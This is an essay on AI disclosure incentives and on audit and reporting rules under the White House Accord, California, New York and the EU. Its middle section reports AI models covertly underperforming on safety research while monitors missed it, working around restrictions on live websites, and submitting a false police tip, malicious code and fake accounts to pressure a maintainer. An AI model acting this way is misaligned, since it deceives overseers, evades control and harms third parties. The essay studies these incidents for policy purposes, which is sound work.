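Suppose a researcher at an AI company is deciding whether to share a worrying result with an outside evaluator. The researcher values their job at $1 million and sees a 2 per cent chance of losing it if they share the result, so D is $20,000. They value the standing they would lose over a false alarm at $20,000, and would pay $130,000 to avoid having kept quiet about a real danger. Their threshold for sharing is therefore a 27 per cent chance that the danger is real. If colleagues are then dismissed and the researcher raises their estimate of the chance of losing the job to 10 per cent, D becomes $100,000 and the threshold rises to 80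 per cent. The researcher would have shared a result with a 40 per cent chance of being a real danger before the dismissals, but not afterwards.

This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because careful employees can't avoid breaking a rule if they don't know which rule the others broke. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to give details about former staff, but it could still tell current staff what they may share with outside evaluators.

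### The false police tip and other bad news

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

Without knowing when Anthropic's staff first noticed the tip, the two-month delay is not good evidence that they held anything back. If they took most of that time to notice it, the cause was weak monitoring. If they noticed it within days and then waited, they understated the problem by delaying their report.

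Anthropic itself disclosed the broader problem on October 9, when it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In a separate report that month, it described a Claude model's conduct during a British government test as "a severe form of dishonesty".

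In November, OpenAI published a still more awkward finding in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 per cent of graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors had mostly missed this behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

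Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, also disclosed bad news about itself. It ran the test Anthropic described, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. During that test in July, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute took until October to publish its account, but the account covered a failure of its own precautions as well as the model's behaviour.

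These disclosures are strong evidence that companies don't always hide embarrassing results, but weaker evidence that they rarely do, because the public sees only what gets published. A company that has released eight unflattering findings may have had ten in total, or eighty. Police and website operators had also witnessed some of Claude's actions and could have come forward, so staying silent might have harmed Anthropic more than reporting them.

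OpenAI's November finding is the most persuasive because outsiders would have struggled to discover it. A warning that a model may quietly do bad work is also unlikely to help sell it, though the company might have hoped to gain credit for its honesty, much as critics suspected Anthropic of using Mythos Preview's dangers as advertising.

These reports all describe how models behaved, not how much harm they could help someone do. A company can admit that its model cheated without giving rivals a reason to hurry or attackers a method. D is therefore lower for these reports than for a dangerous capability finding. The same company might be less frank about what an unreleased model can do.

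### Terms that would protect an outside evaluator

An evaluator's contract can reduce D directly. In the example above, guaranteed access for several years lowered the outside evaluator's threshold from 60 to 30 per cent. The guarantee would need to last well beyond the next report, because an evaluator whose access was about to expire, like a Belgian auditor in the last year of a fixed term, would be easy to drop after an unwelcome finding.

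The evaluator also needs the right to publish its conclusions. A developer has a legitimate interest in removing a working attack method or a trade secret, so the contract could let it request specific deletions within, say, 30 days. The developer should not be able to delete the overall finding, how much time the evaluator had, or which version of the model the evaluator tested.

Better access would also address weak testing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators may have tested models with safeguards on because they couldn't get versions without them. An evaluator with permission to publish but only a few days to test might produce an honest report that misses the danger.

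A register of evaluations would make missing reports visible. Suppose independent evaluators complete ten evaluations, three of them alarming, and developers block two of the alarming reports. Readers see eight reports, one of them alarming, and conclude that about 13 per cent of models are dangerous instead of 30 per cent. If evaluators had to list each evaluation when it began, readers would know that two reports were missing and could ask why.

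None of this stops a developer from choosing a more lenient evaluator once the contract ends, which is the AI version of opinion shopping. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, and preferably pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. But a poor evaluator would then be harder to replace.

### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

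Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on September 29, 2026, sets out four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

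The companies have until December 31 to form the internal team and hire the auditor. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they committed to having minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by then. So an auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish.

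The accord should help with weak testing, since a second group will look for mistakes in the controls. Reporting to an independent board committee could also help an employee or auditor whose findings managers would rather ignore. But the company still hires the auditor, so an auditor could lose its contract for a frank report. The reports also go to the board, and none of the four layers requires directors to disclose a finding they want to keep from the public or the government.

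A company could also satisfy the accord without learning how dangerous its model is. An auditor might confirm that staff ran every required test and recorded the results correctly, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a severe danger. In Bova and colleagues' model, this would mean that the controls were working but sensitivity above level 6 was still only 0.1.

According to Mascellino, President Trump called the accord morally binding and thought that AI companies should police themselves. Auditors warned more often after Enron, when silence had become riskier for them. But breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, so the accord alone adds little to M beyond embarrassment.

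The government's own standards are also hard for outsiders to judge. In August, the White House met with AI companies to discuss a framework for evaluating models but would not release it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There may be good security reasons to keep test questions secret, but they don't apply to rules about who must report what to whom.

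### Disclosure duties in California, New York and the EU

The law now requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act already apply to the largest developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
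| Public information | Summary of severe risks and test results with each new model | Similar to California's | Summaries where needed to manage the risk |
| Information for government | Incidents, and regular summaries of risks from models used internally | Incidents | Incidents, and a detailed report on each of the riskiest models |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
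| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's detailed reports and its incident deadlines come from a code of practice. Developers can decline to sign it, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Bowen and colleagues praised an early draft of the code because it required developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards.

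California and the EU both let a developer tell the government more than it tells the public. Companies publishing under California's law may leave out trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of information they left out and why. A developer worried only about public disclosure can therefore give officials the details without giving them to attackers, so that worry is a poor reason to tell officials nothing.

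A developer worried about its own costs will disclose more only if understating a finding costs it money. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalizing such statements is better than waiting to penalize the developer after an attack, because the penalty depends on what the developer knew when it wrote the report and so can apply even if the danger never leads to harm.

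The size of the penalty matters, however. In the example, the developer's threshold was 50 per cent and the chance of a real danger was 40 per cent. A certain penalty of $1 million for understating the finding would lower the threshold only to 59/120, or about 49 per cent, so the developer would still understate it. The expected penalty would have to be above $12 million to change its decision. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, so a little more than a 2 per cent chance of paying it would be enough.

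Deadlines for reporting incidents can also put the greatest burden on the companies that monitor their models most closely. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may never face a deadline. The law therefore needs to require adequate monitoring as well as prompt reporting.

California also protects employees who assess severe risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who shared a worrying result with an organisation such as METR would not clearly be protected, even if the company had invited METR in. A short amendment could protect employees who report dangers to evaluators the company has already engaged, while still letting the company punish those who give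 evaluators information unrelated to safety.

The EU's AI Office could use the reports it receives to find out why companies understate dangers. It could compare each confidential report with the developer's public statements, and commission independent tests of a random selection of the models. If the confidential reports matched the independent results but the public statements were less complete, the developers were probably worried about publicity. If both omitted dangers that the independent tests found, the Office would need to inspect the companies' test records to learn whether they had missed those dangers or left them out.
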